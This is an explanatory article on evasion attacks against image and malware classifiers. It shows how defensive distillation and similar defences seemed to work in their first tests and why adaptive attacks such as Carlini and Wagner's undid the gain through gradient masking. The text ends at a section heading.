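# Defensive distillation and secure support vector machines: how two defences against evasion fared under adaptive attack

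## What is an evasion attack, and what would count as a defence against one?

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A spammer attempts one by padding an advertisement with words from ordinary business mail, and a malware author does so by adding harmless code to a malicious app until a detector lets it through. The attack leaves the classifier itself unchanged, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data and is not covered here. The altered input in a successful evasion attack is called an adversarial example, and it is usually close to an input that the classifier gets right.

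Proposals for stopping such attacks are plentiful: Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. Two of the proposals are the subject here. Defensive distillation, from 2015, retrains a neural network on softened versions of its own labels. The secure support vector machine, or Sec-SVM, from 2017, is a malware detector that limits how much any single feature can count. Both did well in their first tests, and both lost most or all of the gain once attackers adapted, though for different reasons. (In the news of 2026 "distillation" mostly means copying a stronger model by training on its outputs, which is a different matter.)

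### Two kinds of classifier

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a grey-scale image, the numbers are pixel intensities between 0 and 1. For an Android app, the malware detector Drebin uses a long list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the app has a particular feature, such as requesting permission to send text messages or containing a call that reads the phone's identifier. Such a list is called a vector, and the set of all possible vectors is the feature space.

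A neural network for classification ends in one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₘ, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest logit always gets the highest probability, so the softmax changes how confident the network looks but not which class it predicts. Defensive distillation changes this step during training by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature.

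A linear support vector machine (linear SVM) is much simpler. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and looks at the sign of the total:

f(x) = w·x + b

Drebin classifies an app as malware if its score is zero or more. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard training problem, which is to choose w and b to minimise ½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), where f(xᵢ) is the score of a training app and yᵢ is +1 if the app is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The max term is the hinge loss. A malicious app with a score of 1.5 has a loss of 0, one with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 even though it is classified correctly, and one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. Training therefore pushes apps some distance past the boundary. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two terms.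 Sec-SVM solves the same problem with added limits on the weights.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and stated the search for them as a minimisation problem. Take a correctly classified image x and a wrong class l, and find the change r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to: the class of x + r is l, and every entry of x + r lies between 0 and 1

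The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The size of the solution is the minimum distance of x. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The untargeted minimum distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted ones. With only two classes, as in malware detection, the two kinds of attack are the same.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for neural networks in general. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum, c times the size of r plus the network's loss for the class l, and searched for a value of c that gave a misclassified image. This finds a change that works, but a smaller one may exist. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that an attack can therefore only establish an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a lower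 bound requires a proof.

Attackers search for these inputs because random changes hardly ever produce them. On handwritten digits, changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel found by search reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but about half were still classified correctly.

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. For example, an input with four entries, (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1), could be changed by adding A = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) or B = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1).

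| Measure | What it computes | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares (ordinary distance) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

B is the smaller change by every measure except L0, where it is twice the size of A. Real attacks can also be small by one measure and large by another. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that is tiny in L∞ but enormous in L0. At the opposite extreme, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes an attack by Su and colleagues that changed one pixel per image and succeeded on 70.97% of the images tested. The choice of measure matters much less for yes-or-no features like Drebin's,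 because L0 and L1 both equal the number of flipped features, L2 is the square root of that number, and L∞ is 1 for any change. Malware researchers therefore tend to count changed features.

All of these measures are proxies. For images, they approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. For spam and malware, they approximate the attacker's trouble and expense, which older work had modelled directly. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave every feature change its own cost and looked for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost version of a spam message that the filter would pass. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also gave each feature its own cost. If every feature's cost is set to one, the total cost is the L1 distance. That simplification is convenient, but much of the assessment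 of Sec-SVM depends on whether it is harmless.

### Which entries to change

An attacker who wants to lower a score needs to know which entries affect it most. The gradient of the score gives, for each entry, the rate at which the score changes as that entry increases. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the weight vector w, and it is the same everywhere. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.2, and the most helpful features its author could add have weights −0.7, −0.4 and −0.2. Any two additions would leave the score above zero, but adding all three brings it to −0.1, so the detector classifies the app as benign.

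In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested such attacks on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing objects from a PDF tends to break it. Adding five to ten got nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack simply raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, to its maximum, then did the same with the next keyword.

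In a neural network the slopes differ from point to point, so an attacker typically takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. There is also a shortcut. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast method that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method. In its targeted form,

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x)),

where the loss is the one for the class the attacker wants. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues put the weakness of neural networks down to their being too linear. In a linear score such a step produces a shift of ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with thousands of inputs this can be large although no single pixel has changed visibly.

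Gradients can also mislead a tester. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked far more robust than SVMs. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output. Their networks squashed the final score into a value g between 0 and 1, which multiplies every gradient by g(1 − g). When g is 0.9999, this factor is about 0.0001, so gradient descent barely moves. Adding a second term to the attack, which pulled the file towards known benign files, made it evade the same networks much more often, showing that the adversarial examples had existed all along. A defence that makes gradients useless but leaves adversarial examples nearby is an instance of gradient masking.

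### From spam filters to deep networks

Research on evasion began with spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that a spammer allowed to add up to 20 words per message could get all 481 spam messages in a test collection past a standard filter, which had previously missed 94 of them. A year later Lowd and Meek considered a spammer who didn't know the filter and could only send test messages and see which ones arrived. The median number of words to change was still only between 10 and 34, and it was lower for the type of filter with more large weights. Before 2010 several groups had already tried spreading a linear filter's weights more evenly, an idea that Sec-SVM later gave a firmer basis. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found similar attacks that year while studying what image networks had learned.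 According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. Changes too small to see were enough, and interest in the subject grew enormously.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli sort attackers by their knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge (the white-box case) knows all four. One with limited knowledge (grey-box) typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it and attacks the surrogate, hoping the results will also fool the real target. The success of such transfer attacks varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made on one model against other models, those models misclassified between 2% and 87% of them.

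In the zero-knowledge (black-box) case, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that "zero" is an exaggeration, because the attacker still has to know at least roughly what the detector examines. For example, padding malware with code that never runs has no effect on a detector that analyses programs as they run.

Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge. Demontis and colleagues grant that a real attacker will seldom have the trained weights, but they still make the assumption because it shows the worst that can happen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing, appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not rest on keeping its design secret. It adds that robustness against an attacker who knows everything carries over to one who knows less,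 but not the reverse. In practice, an attacker's lack of knowledge may not protect a system much anyway. On the PDF detectors, attacks using surrogate models trained on just 100 files did nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who could only query the filter, came within 17% of the lowest possible cost more than half the time, excluding the 16% to 28% of runs in which the search failed to get started.

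A defence can look stronger than it is when the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector on a nonlinear SVM and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one, and Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. Their 2013 attack was a fixed attack, an existing method run unchanged against a new target, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The first defence in this literature, a spam filter hardened by Dalvi and colleagues, wasn't tested against an adaptive attack either. It went back to missing only 93 of the 481 spam messages, but the spammer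 in that test believed that the filter had no defence.

### What a defence can claim

Defenders usually make one of two claims. The first is that fewer attacks succeed within a budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The second is that the minimum distance, the smallest change that evades the classifier, is larger, generally as an average over many inputs. If an attack always finds that smallest change, both measures can be calculated from the same data, because the success rate at a given budget is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is within it.

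Success rate at a fixed budget and average minimum distance can give very different impressions of the same defence. Imagine five malicious apps that need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 changed features to evade a detector, and a defence that raises the first three figures to 6 and leaves the others unchanged. At a budget of 5 changes, the success rate drops from 60% to zero. At a budget of 10, it is 80% with or without the defence. The average minimum distance rises from 7.8 to 9.4. Biggio and Roli therefore ask for the whole security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy or detection rate against the budget. They also ask for attacks that use the full budget to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible.

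Such a curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. If the attack fails because it lacks a usable gradient, the success rate counts that failure as though no adversarial example existed. A weak attack that settles for larger changes than necessary also inflates the minimum distance. Slowing the attacker down does not count as a defence either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if two defences are equally robust, but one takes one second to break and the other takes ten, the extra nine seconds add no robustness.

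## How does defensive distillation work, and what did its authors report?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to protect neural networks against evasion without altering their architecture, slowing them down or reducing their accuracy. Their method, defensive distillation, changes only the training. The defender trains the network twice, and the second round uses the probabilities produced by the first-round network as labels.

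Both rounds use a softmax with a temperature T:

softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, which turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 5 the same logits give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and at T = 20 they give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. As T grows, the probability of each of the m classes approaches 1/m, but the ranking of the classes stays the same.

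### The training steps

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the training images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 20. These labels are hard: the label of a handwritten 7 has a one for the class 7 and zeros for the other nine digits.
2. Run the teacher on the same training images, still at temperature T, and keep the probabilities it gives for each image. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for the class 7 and 0.4 for the class 1.
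3. Train a new network of the same shape, the distilled network, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the distilled network. The teacher has no further role.

Steps 1 and 3 use different losses. Let F(x) be the teacher's probabilities for an image x and G(x) the distilled network's, both at temperature T. The teacher's loss on an image of class y is −log F_y(x), which keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises towards 1. The distilled network's loss is −Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) log Gᵢ(x), which weights each class by the probability the teacher gave it.

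Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had already trained one network on another's probabilities. Their purpose was compression, getting a small network to perform almost as well as a large one or a group of them. They argued that much of what a large network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the class 3 and 10⁻⁹ for the class 7, and another 2 may get the reverse. Training on these probabilities teaches the small network which 2s resemble which other digits. But numbers that small hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature, T. Dividing the logits by T replaces the ratio of any two probabilities with its T-th root. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, T = 20 would turn the probabilities for the first image into 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19.

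The technique worked well on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one number, the bias for class 3, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, using what it had learned about 3s from the soft labels of other digits.

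Defensive distillation differs from this recipe in method as well as purpose. The distilled network is as large as the teacher, so there is no compression. It learns from soft labels alone, whereas Hinton and colleagues got their best results by also using the correct labels, with a low weight. They also raised the temperature of a large network that was already trained, while the defence trains the teacher at the high temperature from the start.

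The change in the teacher's training affects how soft its labels are. A teacher trained on hard labels at T = 20 minimises its loss by pushing its probabilities at that temperature towards 0 and 1, just as an ordinary network does at T = 1. It can do this by producing logits twenty times as large. To the extent that it succeeds, its "soft" labels are no softer than an ordinary network's probabilities.

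### Why it was supposed to work

The informal argument for the defence is that it reduces overfitting. A hard label pushes the network towards complete confidence that a badly written 7 is a 7, even if it looks much like a 1. Soft labels should produce a smoother network that behaves sensibly near its training images, where adversarial examples also lie. In Carlini and Wagner's reconstruction of the reasoning, if adversarial examples sit in "blind spots" of a highly nonlinear network, then less overfitting might remove some of those blind spots. They add that the idea's failure is less surprising if Goodfellow and colleagues were right to blame the networks' linearity for adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt the argument when they left the usual remedies for overfitting out of their comparison because "adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting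 problem".

#### The argument from sensitivity

A more precise argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives, for every class i and every input entry j, the rate at which the probability Fᵢ changes as the entry xⱼ increases. Differentiating the softmax at temperature T gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues conclude that, "for fixed values of the logits", a higher temperature shrinks every slope, both because of the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them. With smaller slopes, an attacker should have to change the input more.

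The argument depends entirely on the logits being fixed, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network has three classes, and brightening one pixel lowers the top logit at a rate of 1, raises the second at a rate of 1 and leaves the third unchanged. A second network, for comparison, has logits, and therefore slopes, that are all twenty times as large.

| Logits | Temperature | Top probability | Slope of the top probability |
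|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.39 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 0.35 | −0.017 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 20 | 0.67 | −0.39 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 1 | 0.999999998 | −0.00000008 |

If the logits stay at 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature to 20 cuts the slope by a factor of about 22, in line with the argument. But a network trained at T = 20 doesn't have to keep those logits. It can fit its labels just as well with logits of 40, 20 and 0, which bring its slope at T = 20 back to −0.39.

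When the defender sets the temperature of this larger-logit network to 1 for use, the slope falls to about a five-millionth of the ordinary network's. But brightening the pixel by 0.5 brings the top two classes level in both networks, since 2 − 0.5 = 1 + 0.5 and 40 − 10 = 20 + 10. The slope of a probability can therefore fall by any factor without changing the minimum distance an attacker must move the input.

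The claim can also fail when the logits really are fixed. With logits of 40, 20 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 20 makes the slope much larger, because the probabilities Fᵢ and Fₗ in the formula also depend on T. At T = 1, one probability is almost 1, and the softmax is almost flat there.

Distilled networks do have larger logits in practice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, summed the absolute values of the logits for each digit. The average sum was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

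Changing the temperature does not change the weights, so Papernot and colleagues reasoned that lowering it to 1 would not undo the benefit, because the lower sensitivity would remain "encoded in the weights". They offered this as an intuition that fitted their experiments and said it needed further formal analysis.

#### The argument from stability

The other formal argument uses a learning-theory result from *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010), which studied when a method that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Roughly, a method is stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes the trained model's loss on any input. As Papernot and colleagues state the theorem, a stable method whose training loss approaches the lowest possible value will generalise, meaning that its expected loss on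 new data approaches the best achievable. They argue that defensive distillation is stable because, at a suitable temperature, changing one training example hardly changes the soft labels. Since distillation also minimises the training loss, they conclude that the distilled network should generalise well.

Stability in the theorem is a property of the trained model's loss, and steady labels alone do not guarantee it. Steady labels may also be useless. Labels that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would be perfectly steady, but the network would learn nothing from them.

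Even without that gap, the theorem does not address inputs chosen by an attacker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define risk as the expected loss on examples drawn at random from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker instead searches for changes that cause errors, and the noise experiment of Szegedy and colleagues showed that such changes do much more harm than random ones. A network can therefore have low risk even if there is an adversarial example close to every image. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that distilled networks generalise better than ordinary ones, and described their analysis as an initial step.

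#### A copy of the teacher

They also noted that the distilled network's loss in step 3 is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so an ideal training procedure would only reproduce the teacher. They explained the difference they observed by saying that real training only approximates the best solution and uses a limited number of examples.

Later work supports them on the narrow point that students copy their teachers imperfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers. A small network on MNIST, given enough additional images, agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. A 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, agreed with its teacher far less often, even with extra computer-generated training images. Stanton and colleagues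 found that difficulties in optimisation were a key reason.

But there is no obvious reason why an imperfect copy should be harder to attack than the original. Stanton and colleagues' students were sometimes more accurate than their teachers, but that doesn't show they were harder to attack. The teacher in defensive distillation is also trained at temperature T. If high-temperature training shrinks the slopes, the teacher should already have small ones when run at T = 1, and step 3 may add very little.

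### The saliency-map attack

The 2015 tests relied on one attack, which several of the same researchers had developed earlier. It is a targeted attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible, so it works with the L0 measure. Its name comes from the saliency map, a score for each pixel or group of pixels that shows how useful changing it would be to the attacker. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the slope of every class's output with respect to every pixel.
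2. For each pair of pixels, add up their slopes to get two numbers. The first, α, is the pair's effect on the output of the target class, and the second, β, is its effect on the outputs of all other classes together.
3. Discard every pair unless α is positive and β is negative, and choose the remaining pair with the largest value of −α·β.
4. Set both pixels to a fixed extreme value, which on MNIST is full intensity.
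5. Go back to step 1 with the altered image. Stop when the network predicts the target class or the number of changed features reaches its limit, which was 112 in these tests.

The attack works with pairs because few single pixels pass the test in step 3. Suppose one pixel raises the target by 4 but raises the other classes by 0.5, and another lowers the target by 1 but lowers the others by 3. Neither passes alone, but together they raise the target by 3 and lower the others by 2.5, for a score of 7.5. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 306,936 pairs. The limit of 112 pixels allows at most 56 rounds.

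This greedy search takes the pair that looks best in each round, without planning ahead. If it succeeds, it gives the usual upper bound on the minimum distance, but a failure gives no bound at all.

"Output" in step 1 can mean either the logits or the softmax probabilities. The attack as first published used the slopes of the logits, but its inventors used the slopes of the probabilities when they attacked distilled networks, as Carlini and Wagner learned from them in correspondence. Because probabilities always sum to one, whatever the target class gains the others lose, so β is −α and the attack picks the pair that raises the target's probability fastest. This version of the attack therefore relied on the same slopes that high-temperature training can flatten.

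### How often the attack succeeded

Papernot and colleagues built two nine-layer networks. One classified MNIST digits with 99.51% accuracy on the test images. The other reached 80.95% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked 100 images at random from each dataset and attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong class, making 900 attempts per network. An attempt succeeded if it reached its target class by changing at most 112 features. They repeated the test on distilled networks trained at nine temperatures.

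| Training temperature | Success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Success on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

At T = 100 the attack reached its target in 4 of the 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of the 900 on CIFAR-10. Above T = 20 the MNIST figures differ by only a handful of attempts, so their order means little, whereas on CIFAR-10 the rate was still falling at the highest temperature. (For CIFAR-10 the paper's running text has 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, slightly different from its own table.)

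Distillation reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by no more than 1.37 percentage points at any temperature, and at T = 20 it was 81.39%, a little higher than without distillation. On MNIST, the loss was always below 1.28 points. At T = 20, the distilled digit network got 99.05% of the 10,000 test images right, compared with 99.51% without distillation, so it made 95 errors instead of 49. That loss would be acceptable if the fall in the attack's success were real.

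#### Soft labels or temperature?

Papernot and colleagues attributed the defence's effect to the knowledge about classes contained in the soft labels. The results at T = 1 do not support that explanation. At that temperature the network is still trained on a teacher's probabilities, yet the attack succeeded almost as often as before distillation on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. This evidence is not decisive, because soft labels at T = 1 are close to hard ones.

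For comparison, they also trained the digit network with fixed soft labels, using 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for every other class regardless of the image. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against this network, compared with less than 1% against the distilled one. They took this as evidence that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes made the difference. But the two networks also differed in the size of their logits, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered. A network that matches labels of 0.9 and 0.01 at T = 1 needs a gap of only about 4.5 between its logits, while training at a high temperature encourages much larger gaps.

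Leaving out the distillation gives a cleaner test of the temperature's effect. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained single networks on ordinary hard labels at different temperatures, then ran and attacked them at T = 1. One of their attacks was untargeted projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient-sign steps and here kept every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Under this attack, a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 0% when trained at T = 1, 0.56% at T = 10, 91.09% at T = 30 and 94.29% at T = 100. The network trained at T = 100 had an accuracy of 95.05% on unaltered images.

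So a very large apparent gain can come from the temperature alone, with no teacher and no soft labels. Xuan and colleagues attribute it partly to weak attack gradients and partly to the attack's lack of a specific target class. They add that the protection does not hold against targeted attacks. Under another attack, devised by Carlini and Wagner, the network trained at T = 100 was only 37.32% accurate, compared with 19.19% at T = 1. Although the 2015 experiment used different networks and a targeted attack, these results make it hard to keep crediting the soft labels without further evidence.

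### Gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰

To find out why the attack failed, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the slopes it relied on for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images in the ordinary network, but for only 172 in the network distilled at T = 100. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images in the ordinary network and for 7,908 in the distilled one. They reported that distillation reduced the slopes by factors larger than 10³⁰, and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around its inputs, so that attackers would need larger changes.

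The argument from sensitivity does not explain a factor of 10³⁰, because at T = 100 the term 1/T accounts for only a factor of 100. Saturation easily explains the rest. When one class is far ahead, the softmax's slopes shrink roughly in proportion to exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the top two logits, and a gap of 69 is enough for 10⁻³⁰. Such gaps are not unusual when the logits' absolute values total several hundred across ten classes, as in the distilled network that Carlini and Wagner measured on MNIST. Biggio and colleagues had seen a milder form of saturation in 2013, when squashed outputs made networks that detect malicious PDF files look robust.

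The confidence figures fit this too. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to its answer, counting wrong answers as zero. The average rose from 71.85% for a network distilled at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so the network's average confidence on the images it got right was about 99.6%. The researchers saw the increase as a benefit and expected higher confidence across much of the input space to "lead to strictly better models". A softmax whose output barely changes with its input would also produce such high confidence.

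The probabilities they reported are harder to reconcile with the tiny gradients. They wrote that success rates levelled off at high temperatures because the probabilities were already close to uniform. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. A top probability of 0.11 at T = 40 implies that the top logit is only about 4 ahead of the rest, far too small a gap to produce slopes below 10⁻³⁰. The most likely explanation is that they raised the network's temperature after training. If so, these probabilities again describe fixed logits rather than the logits that high-temperature training produces.

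### Did the minimum distance grow?

Papernot and colleagues also claimed that distillation increased the distance between inputs and adversarial examples. They defined a network's robustness as the average minimum distance from its inputs to an adversarial example, measured here as the share of features changed. They estimated it with the saliency-map attack on all 10,000 test images. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. (Another passage of the paper gives the higher figure as 14.08%.) On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%. This claim matters more than the lower success rate, which might only mean that one attack worked less well. A longer minimum distance would mean that the adversarial examples themselves were further from the inputs.

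The MNIST figures correspond to about 12 and 108 pixels. The attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the image's 784. The distilled network's measured robustness is therefore just below the highest value the procedure could produce, and seems mostly to reflect that limit.

That is an inference, since the paper does not state how failed attempts entered the average, but the success rates are consistent with it. At T = 20, only 12 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images withstood all nine attacks. If those 88 counted as 112 pixels each and the other 12 as about 80, the average would be 13.8%. An attack that never succeeded would have scored 14.3%, or an "increase" of about 820%.

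A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 112 changes affect 3.6% of its features. The reported 2.56% is further below that limit, as one would expect given that more of the attacks succeeded.

The limit was a reasonable cut-off for counting successes. Earlier tests with human participants had suggested that people start to misread digits, or notice the tampering, when roughly that many pixels have changed, and an attack that needs more is of little use to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. But the average is misleading when it includes failures at the cut-off as though they were distances. An average of 13.79% does not rule out adversarial examples a dozen pixels away that the attack could not find. Later writers nevertheless treated the figure as a distance. Carlini and Wagner, for example, describe the defence as having raised the average number of pixels required from 2% to 14%.

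### A second attack, and the question of adaptation

Papernot and colleagues wrote that the defence might still be vulnerable to attacks they had not tested, namely the fast gradient sign method, the kind of optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used, or genetic algorithms, which search by random variation and selection. But they thought distillation would probably help against these as well.

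The following year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method. They used the same MNIST network design and attacked all 10,000 test images, letting every pixel change by ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against the ordinary network. Against distilled networks, the success rate fell as the temperature rose, to less than 1.5% at T = 100.

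This extended the evidence to a method that makes small changes to every pixel, whereas the saliency-map attack makes large changes to a few. However, both attacks share a weakness because they take their directions from the network's gradients. Smaller gradients alone could not have stopped the new attack. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient 10³⁰ times smaller produces the same step unless the computer has rounded it to zero. Either this rounding stopped the attack, or the gradients' directions had become less useful.

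Neither publication included an adaptive attack. Papernot and colleagues considered the possibility but argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already designed to be approximately optimal against any network. This overstated the strength of the saliency-map attack, a greedy search that can miss a small change even where one exists. They wrote that if an attacker knew a network had gone through defensive distillation, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". Carlini and Wagner found a way to do so in 2016, and Papernot and McDaniel proposed a revised version of the defence in 2017.

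## Why did defensive distillation fail once the attack was changed?

Distilled networks still had adversarial examples close to their inputs, but the attacks that failed in 2015 and 2016 couldn't find them because they relied on gradients that passed through the softmax. Training at a high temperature had scaled up the softmax's inputs, which left the softmax so flat that computers rounded those gradients to zero. Carlini and Wagner first recovered the gradient by undoing the scaling, then designed a stronger attack that bypasses the softmax. Little of the reported gain in robustness remained under their attacks, though their results suggest that distillation moved adversarial examples somewhat further away.

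### How the gradient disappears

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap g between the two logits. The winning class has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and p changes with g at a rate of p(1 − p). If an ordinary network has a gap of 4 on some image, a network trained at T = 20 can fit the same labels with a gap of 80, and one trained at T = 100 with a gap of 400.

| Training temperature | Logit gap | Softmax slope at T = 1 | The same in 32-bit arithmetic | Slope after dividing the logits by T |
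|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.018 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 | 0.018 |

Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. A gap of 104 is enough to produce a number that small. An attacker can in principle still use a slope of 10⁻³⁵, because they only need to know which pixels have the largest slopes. But the saliency-map attack scores each pair of pixels by multiplying two slopes, and the product of two numbers near 10⁻³⁵ also rounds to zero.

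Dividing the logits by T before the softmax brings the gap back to 4 and the slope back to 0.018. This doesn't change the predicted class, because dividing both logits by 100 leaves the larger one larger. The decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, never moved, because changing a pixel now changes the gap by 100 times as much, which offsets the gap being 100 times wider.

In real networks, distillation at temperature T does not make the logits exactly T times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, the logit sums varied widely between images, with a mean of 482 and a standard deviation of 457. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a network at T = 30 and found logits about 15 times larger than usual, not 30. Some images probably keep a usable gradient, which may be why the original attack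 still succeeded occasionally.

Katzir and Elovici also trained single networks at a high temperature, with no teacher, and ran them at T = 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were as accurate and as resistant to attack as distilled ones. These results, and similar ones from Xuan and colleagues, make it very likely that the apparent protection came from the temperature and not from the soft labels.

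The defence's inventors later accepted this diagnosis. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that the defence could now be evaded, and that it "destroys gradients essential to the heuristics of attacks" instead of reducing the model's error. This is the gradient masking described earlier.

### Why using the logits did not help

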